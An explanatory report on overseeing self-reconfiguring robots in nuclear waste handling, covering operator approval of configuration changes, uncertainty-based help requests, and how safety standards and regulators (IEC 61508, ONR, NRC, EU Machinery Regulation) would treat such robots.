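Aviation has an example of a machine that changed its behaviour just before people took over. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight software switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One pilot read the new mode aloud from the display, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The change of mode was only one factor in the accident, but the case suggests that naming a new configuration on a screen is not enough to ensure that a human supervisor responds correctly.

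The display for the sorting arm should therefore show how the change affects the operator: the view now moves with the wrist, the arm is slower, and positions are accurate to 6 millimetres. The software can also hide some differences. Talha proposed an "orbital camera" that lets the operator choose any view of the scene and converts the robot's movements to match, so that pushing the joystick left still moves the robot left on the screen. The same conversion would help after a change of camera, but not after a change in what the robot can do, such as a weaker grip.

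The operator also needs an up-to-date record of the robot's configuration. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British professional body for engineers, recommends formal control of changes to software, data and algorithms throughout a system's life, because changes in service can harm its integrity. In an ordinary plant, an engineer updates the record, but a robot that reconfigures itself must do so automatically. The record must also be available outside the cell in case the robot fails.

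### Explaining a change

An operator can check a rational agent's reasoning in seconds because its beliefs, goals and plans are readable. After a camera change, for example, the log could show the belief "the overhead picture is blurred", the goal of locating a piece to within 6 millimetres, and the plan that these two triggered. It could also list the configurations the agent ruled out and the requirement each one failed.

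Tests with people give some support for such explanations. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed several unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent, which recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. Participants did eight missions at each of three levels of explanation. The first level gave basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added its uncertainty. The agent's first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions. People made better choices as the explanations became fuller, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload.

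People have good reason to read the explanations of an agent that is wrong three times in eight, though. A reliable robot might be wrong once in 50 changes, and its operator would soon learn to click "approve". Explanations can make this worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. The people in the study judged reviews and answered test questions rather than supervising robots, but an operator could also take a clear explanation as proof that the diagnosis is right.

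The agent's log accurately records its decision, but it cannot show that the belief behind the decision was true. If steam blurred the picture and has since cleared, the explanation will still make sense. The display should therefore show the evidence next to the explanation, such as the latest image of the fixed mark on the table and an older one for comparison.

### Robots that stop and ask

A robot can also ask for help before it fails. Technische Universität München's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026) describes a robot that does this, which the university presented in November 2026. A vision-language-action model controls the robot. When the model is unsure what to do, the robot stops, and a researcher works through the movement with it. The recording of this session becomes new training data. Ralf Römer, who led the work with Angela Schoellig, says that concentrating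 on the uncertain situations reduces the training required by up to 20%.

A way to measure such uncertainty appears in a paper from the same group. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, train two copies of a model on the same data in a different random order. In familiar situations the copies learn nearly the same thing, and in unfamiliar ones they tend to differ. Each copy produces a movement by starting from random numbers and correcting them in ten steps. The uncertainty score is roughly

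average over the steps of s/(1 − s) × |v₁ − v₂|²,

where s is how far the process has advanced, from 0 to 1, and v₁ and v₂ are the corrections that the two copies would make. Disagreement near the end therefore counts for more. The team set the alarm threshold using only successful runs, ten for each task on the real robot, so nobody had to cause failures on purpose.

Across simulated and real tasks, the score correctly classified 81% of successful runs as successful. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on good and bad runs, was 72%, which implies that it detected about 63% of failures. If 10 of 100 tasks were going to fail, a robot with these rates would stop for about six and miss four. It would also stop during 17 of the 90 tasks that would have gone well, calling the operator each time.

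The scores were more useful for choosing what to teach. On three real tasks, such as putting a toy brick in a drawer and closing the drawer, the robot reached an average success rate of 47% after 150 demonstrations, compared with 39% for the best alternative, though 47% is still far too low for handling radioactive waste. The other methods needed at least 30 more demonstrations to reach 47%, if they reached it at all.

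A higher success rate may also come with extra human work that it doesn't measure. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that a robot can succeed more often simply by handing more of its actions to an expert.

The Munich robot stores each new skill in an adapter, a small addition to the network, so that new training does not overwrite old skills. *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can work, in which the original network stays fixed and each new task adds about 2% to its size. Each task gets a small network that learns to reconstruct the internal signals typical of that task. While the robot works, the software activates the adapter whose network best reconstructs the current signals.

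Choosing an adapter is a small reconfiguration at PACT level 5, and the robot may do it without the operator noticing. Because the rule always selects the best match, even when every match is poor, the separate check on uncertainty is essential.

At a nuclear site, nobody could stand beside the arm and guide it, so an operator would have to demonstrate the movement by remote control, with all the difficulties that Talha found. The robot also does not diagnose its own faults. If radiation were darkening its camera, the robot might stop because the pictures had become unfamiliar, but a new demonstration would only teach it to work with that day's bad pictures. The operator would have to recognise that the camera needed replacing.

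### Listing the uncertainties beforehand

Some of the supervisor's work can move to the design stage, when nobody is under pressure. With RoboULM, a tool that Sartaj and colleagues tested with 16 practitioners, an engineer and a language model list a robot's uncertainties together. The engineer supplies the robot's requirements and asks a question, such as what could disturb its force readings. The model classifies each uncertainty in 12 ways, including how serious it is, whether it could spread to other components, and whether it comes from missing knowledge or from chance. It gives a short reason for each classification.

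The engineer can then score the answers from 1 to 10, give an example from experience, or point the model to a closer category. Practitioners rated the structured questions highest, at 4.25 out of 5, and the model's answers 3.56. One complaint was that the model sometimes produced a new answer when asked to improve the old one. The four robots were a mobile robot, a laptop dismantler, a factory robot and a ship, so the tool has not yet been tried in a waste cell.

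Such a list could help a site decide in advance which changes a robot may make alone. A low-risk uncertainty that stays within one component might justify level 5, while one that could spread might require approval. The people who will supervise the robot should take part, because they would learn how it can fail before they have to deal with a failure.

### Which changes a person should approve

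Human approval is most justified when a change is hard to undo or a mistake could release radioactive material. A person may also know things that are missing from the robot's self-model, such as that a colleague knocked the table an hour ago or that the next drum contains liquid. Approval also makes it clear who accepted the risk. It seems worth having a person review any change to the robot's goals, any relaxed limit and any configuration the robot has never used.

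Requiring the operator to approve every change would waste time. Suppose one proposed change in 50 is wrong, the operator needs two minutes to review each proposal, and careful reading catches half of the wrong ones. In 100 proposals, the operator would spend 200 minutes to catch one mistake. That is worthwhile if the mistake would have made the robot drop a leaking canister, but not if it would have made a picture slightly too dark. Reviewing every change might also be counterproductive, because someone who approves dozens of harmless changes a day is likely to pay less attention to a dangerous one.

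Approval also takes time that the robot may not have. At 10 grays an hour, a robot that waits half an hour absorbs 5 grays, about a twentieth of what an unshielded computer can tolerate. The UX-1 mine explorer has no real-time link to an operator, and a message to Mars and back can take more than 40 minutes. Direct teleoperation does not solve this problem, because it becomes less effective and less stable as delays grow, as *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020) notes.

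A broken link is a particular problem at level 4, where the robot acts unless someone objects. Silence could mean that the operator agrees, or that the message never arrived. If the robot can't tell the difference, level 4 becomes level 5 as soon as the link fails. The robot should therefore start its countdown only after it receives a signal that the operator has opened the message.

Operators can avoid much of this by approving changes in advance. Before Quince entered the reactor building, for instance, its operators could have authorised it to turn back if it lost contact for five minutes. The permission should list the allowed configurations, the conditions for using each one, and what the robot must do if none of those conditions is met.

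## What a nuclear regulator would have to be shown

Operators can approve a robot's changes in advance only if their site has permission to use such a robot. To get it, the company that runs the site writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines samples of the argument and can withhold permission for the riskiest work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor based on a safety analysis report that describes the plant in detail.

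Both systems approve a known design. The sorting arm's safety case would list its cameras, software versions and speed limits, and would no longer match the arm if any of them changed. Sites therefore control modifications strictly. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, explains that even a new setpoint, or a new transmitter with a different measurement range, can require engineers to revisit the original hazard analysis. The robot would make a change of that sort in seconds when it switched from one overhead camera to two less precise backups.

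### Is a reconfiguration a modification?

Licence Condition 22, which applies to every licensed nuclear site in Britain, requires the site company to control any modification or experiment on existing plant that may affect safety. The company must classify modifications by their safety significance and justify them in writing. ONR can require its consent for some modifications, but the company approves most minor ones under its own procedures.

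In the United States, the rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets a reactor's owner change the plant without a licence amendment if the change does not alter the technical specifications and passes eight tests. For example, the change must not make a new type of accident possible, or more than minimally increase the frequency of one already analysed. The owner has to keep a written evaluation. Fuel plants and the Department of Energy's clean-up sites have similar rules.

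Neither rule mentions robots that reconfigure themselves, but older equipment offers a guide. When a cooling pump fails and a standby pump starts, nobody treats the switch as a modification, because the safety case describes both pumps and the conditions for changing over. By the same reasoning, an arm that switches to a configuration described in its safety case is using an approved design. An arm that assembles a configuration nobody has assessed is modifying the plant, without the written justification that the rules demand. A regulator could draw the line elsewhere, but the likely results for the sorting arm are these:

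| What the robot does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Lengthens a camera's exposure within a stated range | Use of the approved design |
| Switches to both backup cameras at reduced speed | Use, if the safety case includes that configuration |
| Combines familiar components in a new way | Modification |
| Rewrites an action's description in its self-model | Unclear |

The last row is awkward because the robot's later choices may change even though no component does. A safety case could allow the agent to mark an unreliable movement as unusable, which resembles taking a faulty pump out of service. But if the agent added a new ability or raised the recorded strength of the brakes, an unsafe configuration might pass every later check, so engineers should make changes like these themselves.

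### Approving a fixed set of configurations

A site could settle most of this by listing the robot's configurations in the safety case, with the conditions for entering and leaving each one. Installing the robot would then count as a single modification, and switching between listed configurations would be ordinary use. Adding a configuration to the list would be a new modification.

A short list can also be tested. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors of safety software, calls for tests of every mode of operation and of the transitions between modes. Free choice among 59,049 configurations allowed about 3.5 billion switches, far too many to test. Suppose instead that the sorting arm has ten components and its list contains one configuration for the healthy arm and one for each single failure.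 That makes 11 configurations and 11 × 10 = 110 switches. Adding a configuration for each of the 45 possible pairs of failures makes 56 configurations and 3,080 switches. Testing each switch once, at a minute per test, would take about 51 hours.

The cost is that the robot must stop whenever its faults fall outside the list, even if some unlisted configuration would work. How often this happens depends on how the parts fail. If each of the ten components has a 2% chance of failing within a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that no more than one has failed by the end of the year is

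0.98¹⁰ + 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ = 98.4%.

The longer list raises this to 99.9%, so letting the robot choose freely among thousands of configurations would add very little. These figures are too optimistic where radiation damages several parts at once, so a site might choose the longer list, or replace parts once they reach a set radiation dose.

Software that generates new configurations would still be useful under this arrangement. When nothing on the list works, Swanbeck and Pryor's solver could generate a new configuration for the engineers outside to assess as a proposed modification. The arm would wait during the assessment, possibly for weeks.

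### The ratings in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety systems. Nuclear power plants have a related standard, IEC 61513. IEC 61508 applies to safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there, for example by cutting power to a robot arm when someone opens the cell door. Each function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. At higher levels, the function must fail less often and developers must use more rigorous methods.

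Part 3 of the standard rates software techniques for each level. The table gives the ratings from IEC (1997), a late draft of the first edition. It also gives the limits on dangerous failures listed in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), which apply to functions that operate continuously or often.

| | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures per hour, below | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
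| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Graceful degradation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

The current edition, from 2010, keeps these ratings in Annex A, Table A.2. The standard uses "dynamic reconfiguration" to mean moving a system's functions onto the parts that still work after a failure, and the sorting arm's change of cameras fits that description well.

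The standard is less consistent about AI. *AI at work* (2021) points out that Part 7, which explains the techniques, describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults.

Graceful degradation, which the standard favours, means keeping the most important functions going by giving up less important ones. A developer could argue that switching between a short, fully tested list of configurations counts as graceful degradation. An assessor might reply that the arm still moves its functions from one set of parts to another, even if engineers planned the move carefully. The list helps the developer's case either way, because it removes much of the unpredictability behind the poor rating.

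### What "not recommended" asks of a developer

The full wording is "positively not recommended", but a developer may still use such a technique. They should explain the reasons in detail during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. The assessor should normally come from an independent department at SIL 2 and from an independent organisation at SIL 3 or 4.

Lundteigen goes further than the table and states that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. Her reasons are mostly about machine learning: training data replaces an explicit specification, engineers cannot review the result as they would ordinary code, and its behaviour may be hard to predict. These objections apply fully to a neural network that chooses configurations, but much less to a rational agent with a few readable plans.

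Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest a way around the rating. They read it as a warning against using AI to respond to faults in the control system, because this would make the system unpredictable. On their reading, the rating would not apply to AI that does part of the control system's normal job. This might help the case for a robot that uses a neural network to recognise objects, but not for a self-reconfiguring robot, which exists to respond to faults.

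A developer could instead try to show that the software is reliable enough by running it for a long time. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement for SIL 4 at 300 million hours without failure, and by the same statistical rule SIL 2 would need about 3 million, or 342 years for one robot. A fleet would accumulate the hours sooner, but the 61508 Association expects developers to justify adding together the hours of different software versions. A similar question would arise for a robot that divides its time among dozens of configurations, because a thousand hours without failure on the main camera are little evidence that the backups are reliable. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* objects more broadly that it may be impossible to prove that software has reached its SIL if nobody can derive its failure rate with confidence.

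The most practical approach is to keep the reconfigurable software out of the safety functions. The 61508 Association treats all the software as safety-related unless the design shows that failures in the rest of the software cannot disturb the safety functions. This is another reason to give the sorting arm a fixed safety layer, in this case a safety controller with its own processor, memory and sensors. The ratings would then apply to that controller, which engineers could build by ordinary methods.

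This separation no longer holds if the arm relies on the Legitimate step to lower its speed limit for the backup cameras, because that step is then a safety function and needs a SIL. Engineers could avoid this by keeping the lower limit at all times, which would reduce the arm's speed by up to a fifth, or by having the safety controller time the images and lower the limit whenever they arrive too slowly.

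### The new edition and the rules for AI

A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting on the final draft of part 3 ended on 13 November 2026, and the record from that date does not yet show that part as published (IEC, 2026). The official summary lists changes including formal methods, software tools and regression testing, but mentions neither rating. The 2025 draft still contained Table A.2. Until the new text appears, developers should assume that the 2010 ratings stand.

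Both entries are under review, according to TR 5469, a technical report on the use of AI in safety systems that ISO and IEC issued in 2024. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report's example of dynamic reconfiguration is a robot that changes the weights of its own neural network as it learns.

One of the two ways TR 5469 classifies AI is by how well engineers can assure the technology. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards, Class II can meet them only with extra methods, and for Class III nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. A verified agent that chooses from a fixed list might qualify as Class I, while a neural network would more likely be Class II or III.

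The usage level depends on what the AI does. These are the levels that matter for a robot in service, with examples from the sorting arm:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions within a safety function | Sets the speed limit that prevents collisions |
| A2 | Helps a safety function without making its decisions | Diagnoses faults in the safety controller |
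| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Chooses cameras, and so changes how often the safety controller must act |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | Sorts waste behind a fully separate safety controller |

Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only during development.

Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose the safety controller fails to act once in every 200 times the arm needs it. If the arm needs it once in ten years, an accident should occur about once in 2,000 years. If a poor choice of cameras means the arm needs it once a year, an accident should occur about once in 200 years, even though the controller is just as reliable.

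TR 5469's example scheme allows learning during service only at level D, where the AI is completely separate from the safety functions. A robot that rewrites its action descriptions or learns new movements from its operator would have to meet that condition. For planned changes to an AI model, TR 5469 recommends deciding during development what may trigger a change and what must happen next, which is similar to a pre-approved list.

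The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain additional requirements. BSI, the British standards body, has published a draft of the new IEC 61508 for comment, and the draft covers Class II technology only in combination with TS 22440. But part 3 of TS 22440, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The new IEC 61508 could therefore appear before the document it relies on for Class II.

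### Working on after a fault

Factory safety systems usually respond to a fault by stopping the machine. In ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a group from German industry proposed letting the machine keep running in a degraded condition instead. They found that no standard at the time described such operation, but they saw no conflict between the idea and existing standards. They compared it to run-flat tyres, which let a driver reach a garage at limited speed and over a limited distance.

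ZVEI's proposal concerns safety functions with two channels, where one can still work after the other fails. A component called the decision-maker evaluates the fault and determines whether the machine may continue operating. The machine may continue for a limited time, or indefinitely with either complementary protective measures or additional safety functions. The remaining risk may rise, but not above the originally acceptable level. The machine must also signal its condition, and the manufacturer must document the faults after which it may continue.

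If the arm had two independent obstacle sensors and one failed, the decision-maker might allow the arm 60 seconds to put down a canister, which could be safer than stopping with the canister in the air. After 60 seconds the arm would stop and wait for repair. It could not keep sorting for months with one sensor, because degraded operation is not meant to become normal.

If an overhead camera only helps the arm find waste, its failure slows sorting but leaves every safety function intact, so ZVEI's time limit would not apply. The safety case has to state which components serve safety functions, and a camera that also serves one must meet the stricter rules.

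### What nuclear regulators have said

According to the IET, British regulators expect a developer to demonstrate safety, normally by following recognised standards, or by arguing from first principles where no suitable standard exists. They do not require a particular technology. The IET recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and uncertainty is high. It also warns that AI has no generally agreed norms of good safety practice.

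In its guidance on computer-based safety systems, ONR asks for two separate lines of evidence. The first is production excellence, which means that the developers worked to a high standard. The second is independent confidence-building, in which people outside the development team examine and test the finished product. This second line is harder to provide for a self-reconfiguring robot because each configuration is, in effect, another finished product. The outside team could test every configuration if the robot were limited to a short list of 11, but only a sample if it could choose from 59,049.

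ONR and the Environment Agency also ran a pilot "sandbox" on AI, in which regulators and industry discussed how site operators might justify proposed uses before they had to submit a real safety case. The subjects included robotics, and the regulators published the results in 2023. Developers can learn early from such discussions what evidence is missing, but taking part does not mean that a product has been approved.

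Researchers and regulators jointly wrote *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use in Hazardous Environments* in 2021. The principles include defining a system's tasks clearly, making its autonomous parts as transparent and verifiable as possible, and checking it both before and during use. Dennis and Fisher helped write the principles, so it is unsurprising that their rational-agent design fits them well.

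The British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper in September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They base the care an application needs on the consequences of a failure and the AI's degree of autonomy. By this approach, a robot that proposes a camera change to an operator needs less evidence than one that makes the change alone, and sorting lightly contaminated gloves needs less than handling highly active liquid. The regulators also advise developers to plan for the AI to fail, since its failures are hard to predict.

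None of these documents sets out a procedure for approving a robot that changes its own software. They point towards a similar first application, in which the robot has little freedom, a failure would do little harm, and conventional equipment provides the protection.

### The European Union's rule on self-evolving machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is more specific. From 20 January 2027, if a safety function relies on machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, an independent body must assess it before the product goes on sale.

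The regulation also sets design rules for control systems with self-evolving behaviour or logic and varying levels of autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. They must record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer sets limits for the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard.

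The regulation defines a substantial modification partly as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so a switch to a listed configuration would not count. A configuration that the robot invents might count if it created a new hazard or increased a risk.

These rules may not apply to the sorting arm. The regulation does not bind sites in Great Britain, and it excludes machinery for nuclear installations where compliance could undermine nuclear safety. The requirement for independent assessment probably would not cover an agent that chooses from a fixed list either, because such an agent does not learn. But companies that sell robots to several industries are likely to design for the EU's rules anyway, and a nuclear site could ask for the same limits and records.

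### A specimen safety argument

The main claim for the sorting arm might be that it can sort the contents of old drums in one particular cell, with or without its overhead camera, at a risk that is as low as reasonably practicable. This is the British legal test. It requires a site to keep reducing a risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Six smaller claims could support the main one:

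| Claim | Available evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A fixed safety controller limits speed and force in every configuration | Established methods for safety controllers, and stopping-distance calculations | Brake performance after years of wear and radiation |
| 2. Each listed configuration is safe for its stated tasks | Calculated position errors and speed limits | Accuracy of irradiated cameras on real waste |
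| 3. The arm can switch safely between listed configurations | A procedure that puts the load down first | Tests of all 110 switches on the real arm |
| 4. The arm never leaves the list | Model checking of the agent, and a separate check on each change | Proof that the running code matches the checked model |
| 5. The arm diagnoses faults correctly | Simulations and small laboratory trials | Error rates for real faults in a radiation field |
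| 6. If no listed configuration works, the arm reaches a safe state and a person takes over | Fixed fallback plans and a record of the current configuration | Trials with leaking containers, and with operators who take over after a change |

Claim 5 has the weakest support, since researchers have little field data and have mostly tested faults they introduced themselves. A good argument should therefore depend on it as little as possible. Suppose the arm has four faults a year that call for a switch, 10% of its switches are wrong, and one wrong switch in 100 would cause an accident if nothing intervened. If the safety controller fails to prevent one such accident in 100, the expected number of accidents a year is

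4 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00004,

or one in 25,000 years. Without the controller it would be one in 250 years.

To make up for the missing controller, the arm would have to reduce its wrong switches from 10% to 0.1%. Showing this at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 3,000 trials without an error, compared with about 30 for the 10% rate that is enough with the controller.

The figure for the controller applies only to accidents it can prevent, though. Limits on speed and force would not stop the arm from putting highly active waste in the wrong bin. To prevent that, the site would need another fixed safeguard, such as a radiation detector that keeps a bin closed when a piece is too active for it. The multiplication is also valid only if failures are independent, so the controller must not share a power supply, a sensor or a position in the radiation field with the equipment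 it protects against.

The safety case is valid only while its assumptions hold, so it should set a maximum radiation dose for each part, a date for retesting the brakes, and a number of wrong diagnoses at which the site withdraws the robot's permission to reconfigure its software by itself.

### Do the rules keep people in danger longer?

Supporters of autonomous robots can object that this caution also harms people. While a developer gathers evidence, people continue to work at gloveboxes and old waste stays in ageing buildings. A safety case that closely assesses the robot's risks but not those of the present arrangements could delay a machine that is imperfect but safer than what it replaces.

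The strength of the objection depends on what the robot would replace. Suppose ten glovebox workers each receive 2 millisieverts a year, and approval takes five years longer than necessary. Their combined extra dose is 0.1 sievert. Radiation protection bodies use a risk of about 4% per sievert for adult workers, so the delay would cause an expected 0.004 cases of serious harm. Cuts and punctures from contaminated tools could add more. In a sealed cell, nobody is receiving a dose, and the main drawback of delay is that the waste stays where it is. That may matter little if the building is sound, but if it is a leaking silo, the delay could be the largest risk.

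Regulators reply that the British test already allows for this, because a site has to compare the robot with the realistic alternatives, including the risk of doing nothing. At Sellafield, ONR has accepted that removing old waste may raise the risk for a time in order to reduce it permanently, and since 2014 it has worked with the site and the government to speed up the removal. A site can therefore cite the danger of delay in its case for a robot, provided it gives evidence for that danger too.

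The regulators can also point out that a hasty approval may cause a longer delay than a careful review, because a stuck robot or a spill could halt work for years. An arm limited to a short list of configurations could start on low-activity waste while its developers collect the diagnosis data still missing for claim 5. Requiring proof for every configuration the software could assemble would be much harder to defend, because developers may never produce that proof.
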